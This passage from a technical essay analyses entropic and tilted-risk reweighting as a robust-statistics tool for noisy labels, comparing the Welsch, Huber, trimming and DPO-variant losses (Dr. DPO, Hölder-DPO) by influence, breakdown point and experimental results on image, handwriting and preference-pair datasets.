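which looks like ℓ when ℓ is small and levels off at a. With squared residuals, this is the Welsch loss, which statisticians have used since the 1970s. The entropic weights also have a normaliser that depends on all the examples, but this doesn't change the answer. Write M for the average of exp(−ℓ_i/a) over the data. The average changed loss is a(1 − M) and the tilted risk is −a log M, so minimising either means maximising M. At a fixed temperature, what statisticians know about the Welsch loss therefore also holds for entropic weights on squared residuals.

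### The most harmful outlier is a moderate one

*Distance-Based Estimation Methods for Models for Discrete and Mixed-Scale Data* gives the formal definition of influence:

IF(x) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εΔ_x) − T(F)] / ε, as ε → 0

where T(F) is the estimate from a distribution F and Δ_x puts all its mass at x. An influence of 2 means that 1% contamination at x moves the estimate by about 0.02.

When we estimate a mean, influence is proportional to the pull of an observation, which is the slope of its loss. With squared loss the pull is the residual r itself (ignoring a factor of 2), so it has no limit. The Huber loss is quadratic up to a threshold c and linear beyond it, which limits the pull to c. Exponential weighting gives

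pull = r · exp(−r²/a)

An observation with residual r pulls on the fit in proportion to r exp(−r²/a). The derivative of this expression is (1 − 2r²/a) exp(−r²/a), which is zero at r = √(a/2). The pull rises up to this point and then falls back towards zero, so exponential weighting is redescending. At the peak, the weight is exp(−1/2), so the most harmful outlier still has about 61% of the weight of a perfectly fitted observation. At three times that residual, the pull is only 5% of its maximum.

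A sensible temperature puts this point well within the range of honest data. Robust methods give up some precision on clean data, and a common compromise is 95% efficiency, meaning that the estimate is as precise as a plain average of 95% as many observations. For normal data with standard deviation 1, this requires a threshold of 1.345 for the Huber loss and a temperature of about 8.9 for exponential weights. The peak is then 2.1 standard deviations from the mean, and about 3.5% of clean observations are farther out than that. The influences are:

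| Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Plain average | Huber loss | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.64 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.64 | 0.0002 |

In the worst case, exponential weighting does slightly worse than the Huber loss. It does better only on distant outliers, which are also the easiest to spot by other means.

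Simulations show the same pattern with larger amounts of contamination. In *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), Klooster and Nielsen drew 80 observations from a normal distribution and added 20 outliers, all on the same side of the true mean. The outliers were about 3.4 standard deviations from the mean in one version and 5.4 in the other. Klooster and Nielsen tested Tukey's redescending method, whose weights reach exactly zero at 4.685 standard deviations, and least trimmed squares, which is hard trimming with squared loss. The table shows the average error, first when the methods are given the true standard deviation (or, for trimming, the number of good observations) and then when they have to estimate it.

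| Method | Near, known | Far, known | Near, estimated | Far, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.685 | 1.085 | 0.685 | 1.085 |
| Huber | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Tukey | 0.305 | 0.001 | 0.516 | 0.196 |
| Least trimmed squares | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

Tukey's method gives almost no weight to far outliers but more to near ones. It loses much of its advantage when the standard deviation is estimated, because the outliers inflate the estimate and the method then downweights them less. Setting a temperature from the spread of contaminated losses is likely to cause the same problem.

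Trimming performs much better here, but the simulation favours it because every outlier lies beyond the most extreme good observation. A cut in the right place therefore removes all the outliers and nothing else. When Klooster and Nielsen drew the good observations from a distribution with heavier tails, trimming the correct number of observations gave an error of 0.043, while Tukey's gave one below 0.001.

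### The starting fit

A redescending loss levels off, so it cannot be convex, and the result can depend on the starting fit, as it did for the line fitted to ten observations. *Robustness and Tractability for Non-convex M-estimators* (2019) describes how a sharper setting of the Welsch loss, which corresponds to a lower temperature, makes the estimate more robust but can make the minimum hard to find. The same loss causes little trouble on data without outliers.

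Hammouda, Ndaoud and Seghouane (2024), in *Robust Regression under Adversarial Contamination*, show how to avoid bad local minima in linear regression. They first fit the line by least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of absolute residuals. This problem is convex, so its solution doesn't depend on a starting point. With enough data and little enough contamination, the solution lies within a fixed distance of the true coefficients, where the Welsch objective is strictly convex with high probability. Minimising the Welsch objective from there leads to the right solution.

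Their adversary knows all the data and the true coefficients but changes only the responses. If it changes a fraction ε of them and the noise has thin tails, the error is of order √(p/n) + ε, up to a logarithmic factor, where p is the number of coefficients. No method can improve much on that rate. If every changed response is far enough off, the ε term disappears, and the fit is about as accurate as if the adversary had done nothing. The ε term therefore comes from moderate outliers, as the influence calculation suggests.

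Changing the inputs is more dangerous. In the earlier example with nine good observations at x = 1, y = 1 and one bad observation at x = 10, y = −10, least absolute deviations gives a slope of −1, which fits the bad observation perfectly, because the total absolute error is 18, against 20 for a slope of 1. A Welsch fit started from that slope would give the bad observation full weight and downweight the good ones. Hammouda and colleagues suggest filtering the inputs first when an adversary may have changed them too.

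Hard trimming has the same weakness. Suppose we fit an ordinary least-squares line in this example, remove the worst-fitted observation and refit. The first line has a slope of −0.83 and fits the bad observation best, so the procedure removes a good one. The refitted line has a slope of −0.85 and still fits the bad observation best, and nothing changes after that.

Better optimisation can help a lot, however. Menickelly and Wild corrupted 40% of the observations in regression problems, half of them through an input and half through the response. On problems with 100 coefficients, a standard heuristic in the statistics language R flagged about 44% of the outliers and 38% of the good observations. Their algorithm, which accounts for the kinks in the trimmed objective, flagged every outlier and no good observations. Menickelly and Wild gave both methods the number of outliers.

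### How much contamination breaks the fit?

For least trimmed squares, the breakdown point (the share of contamination that can move an estimate without limit) equals the share of observations the method removes, up to 50%. This holds for both means and regression, provided the algorithm finds the global minimum. But removing half the data as a precaution makes the estimate much less precise when the data are clean. Klooster and Nielsen report an efficiency of only about 7% on clean normal data.

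The median and the Huber estimator of a mean also have a breakdown point of 50%. For redescending estimators it is lower, and one can work it out for entropic weights at a fixed temperature. Minimising the tilted risk means maximising the sum of exp(−ℓ_i/a). If m bad observations sit together very far away, a fit at their location has a sum of m. A fit to the h good observations has a sum of hg, where g is the average of exp(−ℓ_i/a) over them. The bad cluster wins when m > hg, so the breakdown point is

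m/(h + m) = g/(1 + g)

For normal data with standard deviation 1, g = 1/√(1 + 2/a), where a is the temperature. The breakdown point is 47% at a temperature of 8.9, 37% at 1 and 18% at 0.1. At a low temperature, the fit can settle on a smaller group instead of the clean majority, because the good observations are spread out and few of them are very close to the fit. Klooster and Nielsen saw this with Tukey's method when they added 40% outliers to a sample of 100 and set the scale to less than about 0.65 of its true value.

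The entropy floor used by Osama and colleagues behaves more like trimming. When the contamination limit is below 50% and the bad observations are within it, weights spread over those observations alone have too little entropy to meet the floor. A fit to them would also have to put some weight on good observations, which would then be very far away. If the bad observations exceed the limit, weights on the good observations alone cannot meet the floor, so some weight must go to the bad ones and the estimate follows them. For a mean, the breakdown point is therefore the contamination limit.

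These figures assume that the bad observations cluster tightly. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* points out that a majority of bad observations cannot break a redescending estimator if they are more spread out than the good ones, and warns against reading the breakdown point as the share of bad data that a method can tolerate. The breakdown point can also overstate robustness, because an estimate can be badly wrong long before it goes to infinity. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) therefore counts how many observations must be moved to shift an estimate by a chosen amount, and gives a formula for estimators with convex losses. With normally distributed data, moving about 19% of the observations can shift the median by half a standard deviation.

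For general losses under negative tilt, the recent theory provides bounds on risk instead of a breakdown point. Aminian and colleagues limit the gap between the true risk and the tilted risk on contaminated data. Suppose the root mean square loss is at most κ under both the clean and the contaminated distribution, and the dataset is so large that sampling error vanishes. Their bound then becomes

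κ²/a + a·D·exp(κ/a)

where D is the total variation distance between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 2. A higher temperature shrinks the first term and eventually increases the second. No such bound in terms of D is possible for the ordinary average when losses are unbounded.

The bound is loose, however. A contamination rate of 10% can make D as large as 0.2, and the bound is then 1.14κ even at the best temperature, which is uninformative because the true risk cannot exceed κ. At 1% contamination, the bound is a more useful 0.30κ. Tilting did better in the paper's experiments than the bound guarantees. In a logistic regression with 35% Gaussian outliers, test risk was 0.30 with ordinary training, 0.20 with a tilt chosen by minimising the bound, and 0.16 with the best tilt from a grid search.

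### Weights that remember earlier losses

So far, each round has computed the weights afresh from the current losses. Majidi, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Exponentiated Gradient Reweighting for Robust Training Under Label Noise and Beyond*, instead update the previous weights:

new w_i ∝ w_i exp(−η ℓ_i)

where η is a learning rate. This rule minimises the weighted loss plus 1/η times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous weights. If the weights start out equal, after T updates they are proportional to exp(−η × the sum of the example's T losses). They are therefore entropic weights on the average past loss, with a temperature of 1/(ηT). At η = 0.1, this temperature is 1 after ten updates and 0.1 after a hundred, so the weights become sharper as training continues.

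The memory smooths out fluctuations in the loss, but it also preserves early mistakes. Suppose a correct but difficult example has a loss of 3.0 for the first ten epochs (passes through the data), while typical examples have a loss of 0.2. With η = 0.1 and one update per epoch, its weight falls to 6% of a typical example's. If the model then fits it as well as the others, the ratio stays at 6%, because equal losses multiply both weights by the same factor.

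Majidi and colleagues fix this by adding an entropy term. With a as its strength, the update becomes

new w_i ∝ [w_i exp(−η ℓ_i)]^r, with r = 1/(1 + ηa)

The exponent r is less than 1, so it shrinks every past difference a little at each step and pulls the weights back towards equality. (The paper's formula for r is inverted and would make it greater than 1.) If the losses stop changing, the weights settle at exp(−ℓ_i/a), the ordinary entropic weights with temperature a. With r = 0.98, the difficult example has 8% of a typical weight when its ten bad epochs end. This rises to 29% after 35 more epochs and 54% after 70. The example does recover, but the experiment that used this value of r lasted only 80 epochs.

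In that experiment, they flipped 40% of the labels in Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Early losses are a poor guide to which labels are wrong, and the network started to fit the wrong labels after about 15 epochs, so they raised η gradually to 0.1 over the first 20 epochs and then reduced it by 5% per epoch. With r fixed, the temperature towards which the weights move rises from 0.2 to 4.4 by the end, so the method downweights suspect examples much less late in training.

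The gains were modest on ImageNet, a larger problem with 1.28 million labelled photographs. Flipping 40% of the labels reduced test accuracy from 72.6% to 65.4%. Reweighting raised it to 67.4%, while a competing method that learns the weights by gradient descent reached 67.2%.

The method also depends on corrupted examples having higher loss than clean ones. When Majidi and colleagues blurred 40% of the Fashion MNIST images instead of changing labels, blurred and sharp images had about the same average loss. They replaced the loss in the weight update with a measure of image sharpness, and accuracy rose from 89.1% to 90.1%.

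### One example at a time

Some learners update the model after every single example. The tilted risk of one example is

(1/t) log[exp(tℓ)] = ℓ

so the tilt t vanishes and only ordinary training remains. The weights give the same result: they have to sum to one, so the only example in the batch always gets a weight of 1, however badly the model fits it.

Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, solve this by dropping the logarithm, so the objective for each example is (1/t) exp(tℓ) and its gradient is exp(tℓ)∇ℓ. The weight exp(tℓ) depends only on the example's own loss, and no normaliser cancels it. With t = −1/a, this objective is the changed loss a[1 − exp(−ℓ/a)] minus the constant a. For squared residuals and negative tilt, the online method is therefore stochastic gradient descent on the Welsch loss.

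One test used a stream of points, 90% of them around one line and 10% around a parallel line four units higher. With t = −0.5, the fit approached the lower line and stayed there, while ordinary training kept fluctuating. These outliers are easy to reject because, if the loss is the squared residual, a point four units away has a weight of 0.0003. With that loss, an outlier's pull on the fit is strongest at one unit, so a parallel line one unit higher would have been a much harder test.

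Without a normaliser, a poor starting fit can also stall training. If the model is four units off on every point, each point gets a weight of 0.0003 and the model hardly changes. Normalised weights would all be equal, and training would proceed as usual. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping a running estimate of the normaliser, which also works when each batch contains a single example.

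## Can the weights tell a wrong label from a difficult or unusual example?

Robust risk minimisation and entropic outlier sparsification both did well in their first tests, where the datasets were small and the experimenters had introduced most of the errors.

For linear regression, Osama and colleagues fitted ten coefficients to 40 observations. About 20% of the responses contained noise with such heavy tails that its variance is undefined, and they set the limit on the contamination rate at a cautious 40%. Across 100 simulated datasets, robust risk minimisation cut the error in the coefficients by almost half compared with least squares. Sever, a method that rejects outliers during gradient-based training, did about as well. This corruption was fairly benign because the noise was symmetric around the right answer, so the bad observations didn't consistently pull the fit in one direction,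 and about a third of the corrupted responses fell within two clean standard deviations of the right answer.

In the logistic regression test, the weights did tell wrong labels from difficult or unusual examples. About 5% of the 100 points formed a tight cluster with the wrong label, and the contamination limit was 30%. Ordinary training and Sever both moved the boundary between the classes towards the cluster, while robust risk minimisation hardly moved it. This is the more impressive result, but the setting made the task easier. A straight line separates the clean points perfectly, so their labels contain no noise and downweighting some of them does little harm. The cluster also lies more than ten standard deviations outside the narrow band that contains the clean points, so a plot of the inputs would have revealed it without any labels.

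Robust risk minimisation also beat Sever at finding the main direction of a cloud of points and at estimating a covariance matrix. The only real data were 683 breast cancer cases. Osama and colleagues changed 40 training labels from malignant to benign, about 10% of the training set, and set the limit at 15%. Their method then classified 250 of 274 test cases correctly, against 245 for both ordinary training and Sever. It recognised 76 of the 97 malignant tumours, compared with 69 for ordinary training and 71 for Sever. A difference of five patients on a single split of the data is weak evidence that the method is more accurate.

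Horenko added uniformly distributed outliers to one side of Gaussian data and compared entropic outlier sparsification with the outlier detectors in MathWorks's standard toolboxes. Entropic outlier sparsification had the highest precision (the share of flagged points that are outliers) across a range of dimensions, sample sizes and outlier proportions, though precision doesn't count the outliers a method misses. Horenko then mislabelled random training examples in three biomedical datasets, one on breast cancer and two on single-cell gene expression. Across 50 cross-validations, adding entropic weights to the classifier that was already the most robust of those tested made it better at ranking positive cases above negative ones at every level of mislabelling.

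These tests don't settle the question for neural networks. A model with three or ten coefficients cannot fit every wrong label in such datasets, but a large network can. Once a network has fitted a wrong label, as happened in Majidi and colleagues' experiment, the loss no longer shows that the label is wrong. The losses therefore have to come from early in training or from a model that never trained on the example. The synthetic tests also contained hardly any correct but unusual examples, so a method could score well by rejecting anything unusual.

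### Other reasons for a high loss

High loss can have causes other than wrong labels like Sydney and difficult cases like the Monty Hall puzzle. A correct label on a question in Welsh may have a high loss because the dataset contains few other Welsh questions. An annotator choosing between two equally good recipes may pick the one that the model happens to score lower, and an annotator who likes blunt answers may disagree with most people without making a mistake.

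An example's training history can help a little to distinguish a wrong label from a difficult image. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tracks the entropy of a model's predictions during training, which measures how undecided the model is about an image and is separate from the entropy of the example weights. Prediction entropy generally falls steadily for correctly labelled images and stays high for mislabelled ones, but it cannot reliably separate mislabelled images from difficult ones. Whether the prediction matches the label is more informative. It usually matches throughout training for easy images, some of the time for difficult ones, and never for most mislabelled ones. This favours weights that accumulate past losses, like those of Majidi and colleagues, over weights that use only the latest loss. However, an example that the model never learns will still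 look mislabelled, even if its label is correct.

Which examples a model never learns depends partly on the model. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked preference pairs by their DPO loss under models trained on the other half of the data, so the models could not have memorised the pairs they scored. The ranking was similar across runs and across models from different developers. They then trained models of several sizes on only the easier pairs. The best share to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. Whether a label is correct doesn't depend on the model's size, so at least some of the pairs that the small model should skip were probably labelled correctly but too hard for it.

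They also reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help, and concluded that wrong labels were not the main problem. But reversing a group of labels corrects more than it spoils only if over half of them are wrong, so the result is compatible with, say, 30% of the hard pairs being mislabelled.

In *RLTHF* (2025), the reward model contradicted 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Reversing these labels before DPO training did improve the model on both datasets, which suggests that most of the reversed labels were wrong, or at least less useful than their opposites. But the paper also reports that the wrong labels were mixed with pairs that are hard to annotate.

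### What human reviewers find

The direct way to tell wrong labels from difficult examples is to have people check the flagged examples. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which people have relabelled twice. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. A single standard network's prediction differs from the original label on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those images have wrong labels. Among images where the predictions of all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers differ from the original label, 61% have wrong labels.

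In a further 26% of that last group, the label is correct but the photograph shows several labelled objects, so another answer would also be correct. Only 11% are difficult in the usual sense, meaning that they show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the models recognises.

Requiring all 66 classifiers to fail makes the flags more reliable but misses most of the errors. Guo's figures imply that this rule catches about a fifth of the wrong labels in the dataset, whereas the single network catches roughly 60%. Ranking the images by the average probability the classifiers assign to the label, which is close to ranking by loss, does about as well as the strict rule. Among the lowest-ranked images, taking as many as the strict rule flags, 58% have wrong labels.

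Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets*, did a similar check on handwriting. They stopped training before the network could overfit and ranked lines of text by the share of characters where the network's output differed from the transcription. The table shows what reviewers found in the 50 highest-ranked lines of three test sets, along with Guo's results.

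| Flagged examples | Wrong in the whole set | Wrong among the flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one network disagrees | 11.1% | 28% |
| ImageNet, all 66 classifiers disagree | 11.1% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), strictest sets of classifiers | 0.8% | about half |
| Muharaf (historical Arabic), top 50 lines | 9.4% | 90% |
| PHTI (Pashto), top 50 lines | 1.3% | 80% |
| Ajami (Hausa and Fulfulde), top 50 lines | 9.2% | 68% |

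The proportion of differences between predictions and labels that are real label errors therefore varies a lot, and a dataset's overall label error rate does not explain the variation. CIFAR-10 has much cleaner labels than ImageNet, but a prediction that differs from a CIFAR-10 label is still a good sign that the label is wrong, because the best classifiers rarely misclassify a correctly labelled image. The more reliable a model is on clean examples, the better a high loss is as evidence of a wrong label.

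The choice of cutoff also matters. On the Ajami test set, flagging every line with more than 25% disagreement caught 66% of the errors, but only 58% of the flagged lines were wrong. With a cutoff of 80%, 92% of the flagged lines were wrong, but flagging caught only 26% of the errors. The correct lines that Al-azzawi and colleagues found among those flagged often contained dense diacritics, or numbers or special symbols, which are rare in the training data. The model would learn even less about these features if lines were downweighted by loss.

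A wrong label can also have a low loss. Most of the Ajami errors that escaped the 25% cut were isolated numerals in the wrong script, which the network read easily. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labels on scanned documents, describes the same problem on a larger scale. Nobody had specified the boundaries between categories, so the errors are frequent and all go in the same direction. A model trained on these labels learns the mistaken convention and applies it with high confidence. Three kinds of automatic detection, including ranking by loss, assume that errors are rare, so the audit relied on human review to estimate the error rate. Entropic weights would miss such errors and also downweight the correct labels that contradict the convention.

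### The opposite weights

A correct example that the model fits poorly needs more weight. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, train the model to minimize the largest loss on any example instead of the average loss. Their algorithm draws examples one at a time, half of the time uniformly and otherwise in proportion to their weights. After each draw, it multiplies the example's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss. They argue that a few examples can be enough to learn a rare situation if the model fits them, and that a low average loss does not ensure this because rare examples hardly affect the average. They also acknowledge that a single outlier can make the result meaningless.

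This formula differs from the one for downweighting only in its sign. In the earlier five-loss example, a positive tilt of 1 gives the fifth example, whose loss is 3.0, a weight of 0.78, about 45 times its entropic weight at temperature 1. Worst-group training, which minimises the loss of the subgroup with the highest loss, also gives more weight to rare subgroups when they have high losses. The positive tilt is better than the negative one if the fifth example is the Monty Hall pair, and worse if it is the Sydney pair.

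Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, try to handle both outliers and subpopulation shift. For an ordinary loss, they first remove a share ε of the data entirely (hard trimming). They then choose the weights that maximise the loss, with each weight capped at 1/α times its value after trimming. This puts all the weight on the worst-fitted share α of the remaining data.

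With ten examples, ε = 10% and α = 20%, the example with the highest loss gets a weight of 0, the next two get 0.56 and 0.44, and the other seven get 0. If the Sydney pair has the highest loss and the Monty Hall pair comes next, the scheme discards the mistake and trains mostly on the puzzle, as one would want. If their order is reversed, it discards the puzzle and trains mostly on the mistake.

Kim and colleagues work on survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. Its usual loss compares patients with one another, so it does not split into one term per example, and they update the two sets of weights by gradient steps instead. They simulated 3,000 patients: 90% from a majority group, 8% from a minority in which one risk factor has the reverse effect, and 2% outliers in which both factors have the reverse effect at twice the strength. They measured performance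 by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly, where guessing gives 0.5. The standard model scored about 0.55 on the group where it did worst. Focusing on high losses without trimming made training erratic. Trimming 5% first stabilised training and raised the score to nearly 0.70.

In the simulation, the outliers contradict the majority more strongly than the minority does, as the method requires. Kim and colleagues got mixed results on medical data to which they had added artificial outliers. With a linear model on METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, the method scored 0.61 on the worst group, against 0.50 for a standard model and 0.57 for a method that focuses on high losses without trimming. On FLC, a dataset about a blood test, it scored 0.631 against 0.618 and 0.626, which are small differences given a standard deviation of about 0.04 between runs.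 It also predicted survival probabilities on FLC less accurately than the standard model did.

Unlike Jo and colleagues' method, this approach doesn't need a clean validation set with known subgroups, but it does assume that errors have higher losses than neglected examples.

### What a single label can reveal

For preference pairs, there is a limit to how well any model can tell a wrong label from a difficult or unusual example. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), which proposes a way of estimating a weight for each pair, derives this limit for the case in which the true margin d, the difference in reward between the two responses, is known exactly.

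Suppose that someone has reversed half of the labels at random. If a label is untouched, it favours the better response with probability σ(|d|). If someone has reversed it, it favours the better response with probability 1 − σ(|d|). The best rule is to call a label flipped when it favours the worse response, and this rule goes wrong exactly when the annotator honestly preferred that response. Its error rate is therefore

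1 − σ(|d|) = 1/(1 + exp(|d|))

This is 50% at d = 0, 27% at d = 1, 12% at d = 2 and 2% at d = 4. For a tie, the label contains no information about whether somebody flipped it.

Flips are usually less common than that, which makes an accusation harder to justify. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a label favouring the worse response is a flip are

[ε/(1 − ε)] · exp(|d|)

where ε is the contamination rate. At a rate of 10% and a margin of 2, the probability is 45%, so the label is more likely to be an honest minority choice than a flip. Only when the margin exceeds log 9, about 2.2, does a flip become the better explanation.

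Finding every flip in a dataset is even harder. The error rate per pair is at most exp(−|d|), so n pairs produce at most n·exp(−|d|) errors on average, a bound that is small only when the margins exceed log n. Luo and colleagues prove that margins slightly above log n are enough for exact recovery as n grows. They also prove that when half the labels are flips and a fixed share of the pairs have margins below some constant, the chance of identifying every flip goes to zero. For 10,000 pairs, log n is 9.2. At that margin, annotators prefer the worse response about once in 10,000 times, and few real comparisons are that clear.

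### Close calls on clean data

Failing to spot a flipped close call may seem harmless, since the responses are almost equally good anyway. But downweighting close calls causes damage even when nobody has flipped anything. Suppose that the true margin is 1 for many similar pairs, so that 73% of honest labels favour the better response. Let p be the probability that the model gives to this choice. At a fixed temperature a, the entropic fit maximises

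0.73 · p^(1/a) + 0.27 · (1 − p)^(1/a)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a fitted margin of a/(a − 1) times the true one when the temperature a is greater than 1. If the true margin is 1, the fitted margin at temperature 4 is 1.33, and the model predicts 79% agreement instead of 73%. At temperature 2 the fitted margin is 2, and the predicted agreement is 88%. At temperature 1 or below, the margin grows without limit because the weights eventually remove the minority. The model gets the direction of the preference right but overestimates how much people agree.

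Luo and colleagues make a related distinction between the direction of a preference and its strength. Clear-cut pairs show the direction, but the strength can be estimated only from close calls, where honest annotators sometimes disagree. If a constant share of the close calls have flipped labels, every estimate of the strength is biased, because a flipped label looks exactly like ordinary disagreement.

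### More than one annotator

Repeated annotation gives an estimate of the margin that does not come from a model trained on the suspect labels, because the share of votes for a response estimates σ(d) directly. It can also expose a fault that affects the whole pair, such as software storing the two responses in the wrong order, so that every vote counts for the wrong one. If a swap is as likely as not and the margin is known to be 2, judging from a single vote whether the responses were swapped gives the wrong answer 12% of the time. The error rate falls to 3.9% with the majority of three independent votes and 1.4% with the majority of five. At a margin of zero, more votes do not help, but a swap does not change the expected vote shares either.

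Collecting more votes doesn't reveal whether a single dissenting vote was a slip or an honest opinion, but it makes the question less important. A developer can train the model to predict the share of votes instead of a single winner. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does this with datasets that have at least two judgements per response. A vote of seven to three becomes a target of 0.7, and nobody has to decide which of the three dissenters made a mistake.

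Annotators' votes help only if they are independent and the question has a correct answer. Ten annotators who all mistake length for quality will agree on the wrong response. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that some preferences remain ill-defined or far from universal even under a structured annotation protocol.

In a small check in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), language models voted on pairs of corrected sentences, and four people then judged 50 pairs with unanimous votes and 50 with votes of two to one. The people reached a consensus on 31 of the unanimous pairs but only 19 of the split ones. Their consensus contradicted the models' choice in 7 unanimous pairs and 8 split ones, so the two groups contained almost the same number of demonstrable errors. The models' disagreement mostly picked out pairs on which people also disagreed.

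## How well do the weights find mislabelled preference pairs?

A single vote per pair can never expose every flipped label, but researchers have proposed several training losses that are meant to find most of the flips or make them harmless. One of these losses turns out to be entropic weighting. The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(m), where m is the margin, so at temperature a the entropic weight is

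w_i ∝ exp[log σ(m_i)/a] = σ(m_i)^(1/a)

This is the model's probability for the observed label, raised to the power 1/a. It works against the factor σ(−m) in the DPO gradient, which favours pairs whose labels the model contradicts. A pair's pull on the model is proportional to the product of the two:

pull ∝ σ(m)^(1/a) · σ(−m)

A pair's pull on the model is strongest when its margin m equals −log a, where a is the temperature. At temperature 1, that margin is zero, and pairs with margins of 2 and −2 have the same pull as each other.

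On the ten pairs, plain DPO multiplied the gradient by 0.12 for the ordinary pairs, 0.88 for the Australia and Monty Hall pairs, and 0.27 for the half-learned router pair. With entropic weights at temperature 1, scaled to average 1, these factors become 0.15, 0.15 and 0.28. The two contradicted labels no longer dominate training, but the planted router pair now has the largest factor of all ten.

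### Dr. DPO is entropic weighting

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO". It minimises

−β′ log E[exp(log σ(m)/β′)]

where E is the average over the training pairs and β′ is a constant. With β′ as the temperature, this is exactly the tilted risk that remains when one eliminates the weights from the entropic problem.

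Wu and colleagues maximise the expected log-likelihood over nearby distributions, so their method looks for the reweighting of the data with the lowest loss. Its name suggests the opposite, because distributionally robust optimisation normally trains a model for the worst reweighting. In their small example, a correct pair has log-likelihood −0.1 and a flipped pair −1.0, and at β′ = 0.1 almost all the weight goes to the correct pair. They call the result a worst-case distribution, but it is the best case, since the worst case would put the weight on the flipped pair.

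*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies distributionally robust optimisation in its usual direction, to protect against users whose preferences differ from those of the annotators. When Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how close other preference distributions are to the training data, the weights rise with the loss. Dr. DPO's weights fall with the loss, so using it to protect minority preferences would have the opposite effect.

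The accompanying guarantee has a similar problem, in that it cannot hold for every reweighting it covers. Under the guarantee, with enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under an ideal reweighting of the pairs, provided that this reweighting is close enough to the data. The unweighted data always meet this condition, but by Jensen's inequality their average loss is at least as high as the Dr. DPO loss.

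Dr. DPO outperformed DPO when Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with random labels reversed. As the share of reversed labels rose from zero to 40%, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 63.6% to 55.2% for DPO and from 66.2% to 58.8% for Dr. DPO. With 40% reversed, GPT-4 preferred the Dr. DPO model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 61.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for DPO. Wu and colleagues do not report how much weight the reversed pairs received in the main experiments.

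### Random flips can cancel without detection

Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 as a default. At that temperature the objective depends only on the average probability that the model gives to the observed labels. Suppose that somebody reverses each label with probability ε, regardless of its content. If the model gave the original label probability p, the pair now contributes, on average,

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

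When ε is below one half, this is an increasing function of p. The flips shrink the differences between candidate models but do not change their order, so in a large enough sample the best model for the noisy labels is also the best for the original ones. This holds even if the flipped pairs do not have low weights, because the probabilities of a label and its reverse always add up to 1, so random flips cancel out on average. Plain DPO lacks this property because its losses for a label and its reverse do not add up to a constant.

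Detecting mislabelled pairs could still help in finite samples, since a flip rate of 40% shrinks the useful signal to a fifth. A drawback is that at temperature 1, honest disagreement between labellers no longer limits the fitted margin.

### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues set out to locate the flips as well as resist them. Fitting a model by DPO amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data and the model, which is very sensitive to contamination. Their method, Hölder-DPO, uses a more robust measure called the density power divergence. With p = σ(m), the loss that they train is

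−(1 + γ) · average of p^γ + γ · average of p^(1+γ)

where γ is a constant, 2 by default.

According to their theory, the influence of a flipped pair is proportional to its DPO gradient times p^γ, the entropic weight at temperature 1/γ. The trained loss differs slightly because it replaces the exact divergence's integral over all possible pairs with an average over the training data. Differentiating this loss gives a pull proportional to p^γ(1 − p)², which at γ = 2 is the square of Dr. DPO's pull at temperature 1. The table gives the pull of a pair relative to that of a pair with margin zero under the same loss.

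| Loss | Margin 2 | Margin 0 | Margin −1 | Margin −2 | Margin −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.76 | 1.96 |
| Dr. DPO, temperature 1 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.005 |

Random flips also cancel under Hölder-DPO at its default setting. The loss on one pair is −3p² + 2p³, and adding the loss for the reversed label gives −1 for any p. So again, getting a good model under random flips doesn't prove that the method detected the flipped pairs.

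### Is Dr. DPO redescending?

Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier DPO variant is redescending, including Dr. DPO. The table already casts doubt on this, and a short calculation settles it. Let A be the average of p^(1/a) over clean pairs and B its average over flipped pairs. At contamination rate ε, the Dr. DPO objective is

−a log[(1 − ε)A + εB]

and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

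−a[(1 − ε)∇A + ε∇B] / [(1 − ε)A + εB]

At the model that fits the clean data best, ∇A is zero. For small ε, the flipped pairs therefore push the model away from it with a force proportional to

ε · a∇B/A, where a∇B is the average of p^(1/a)(1 − p)∇m over flipped pairs

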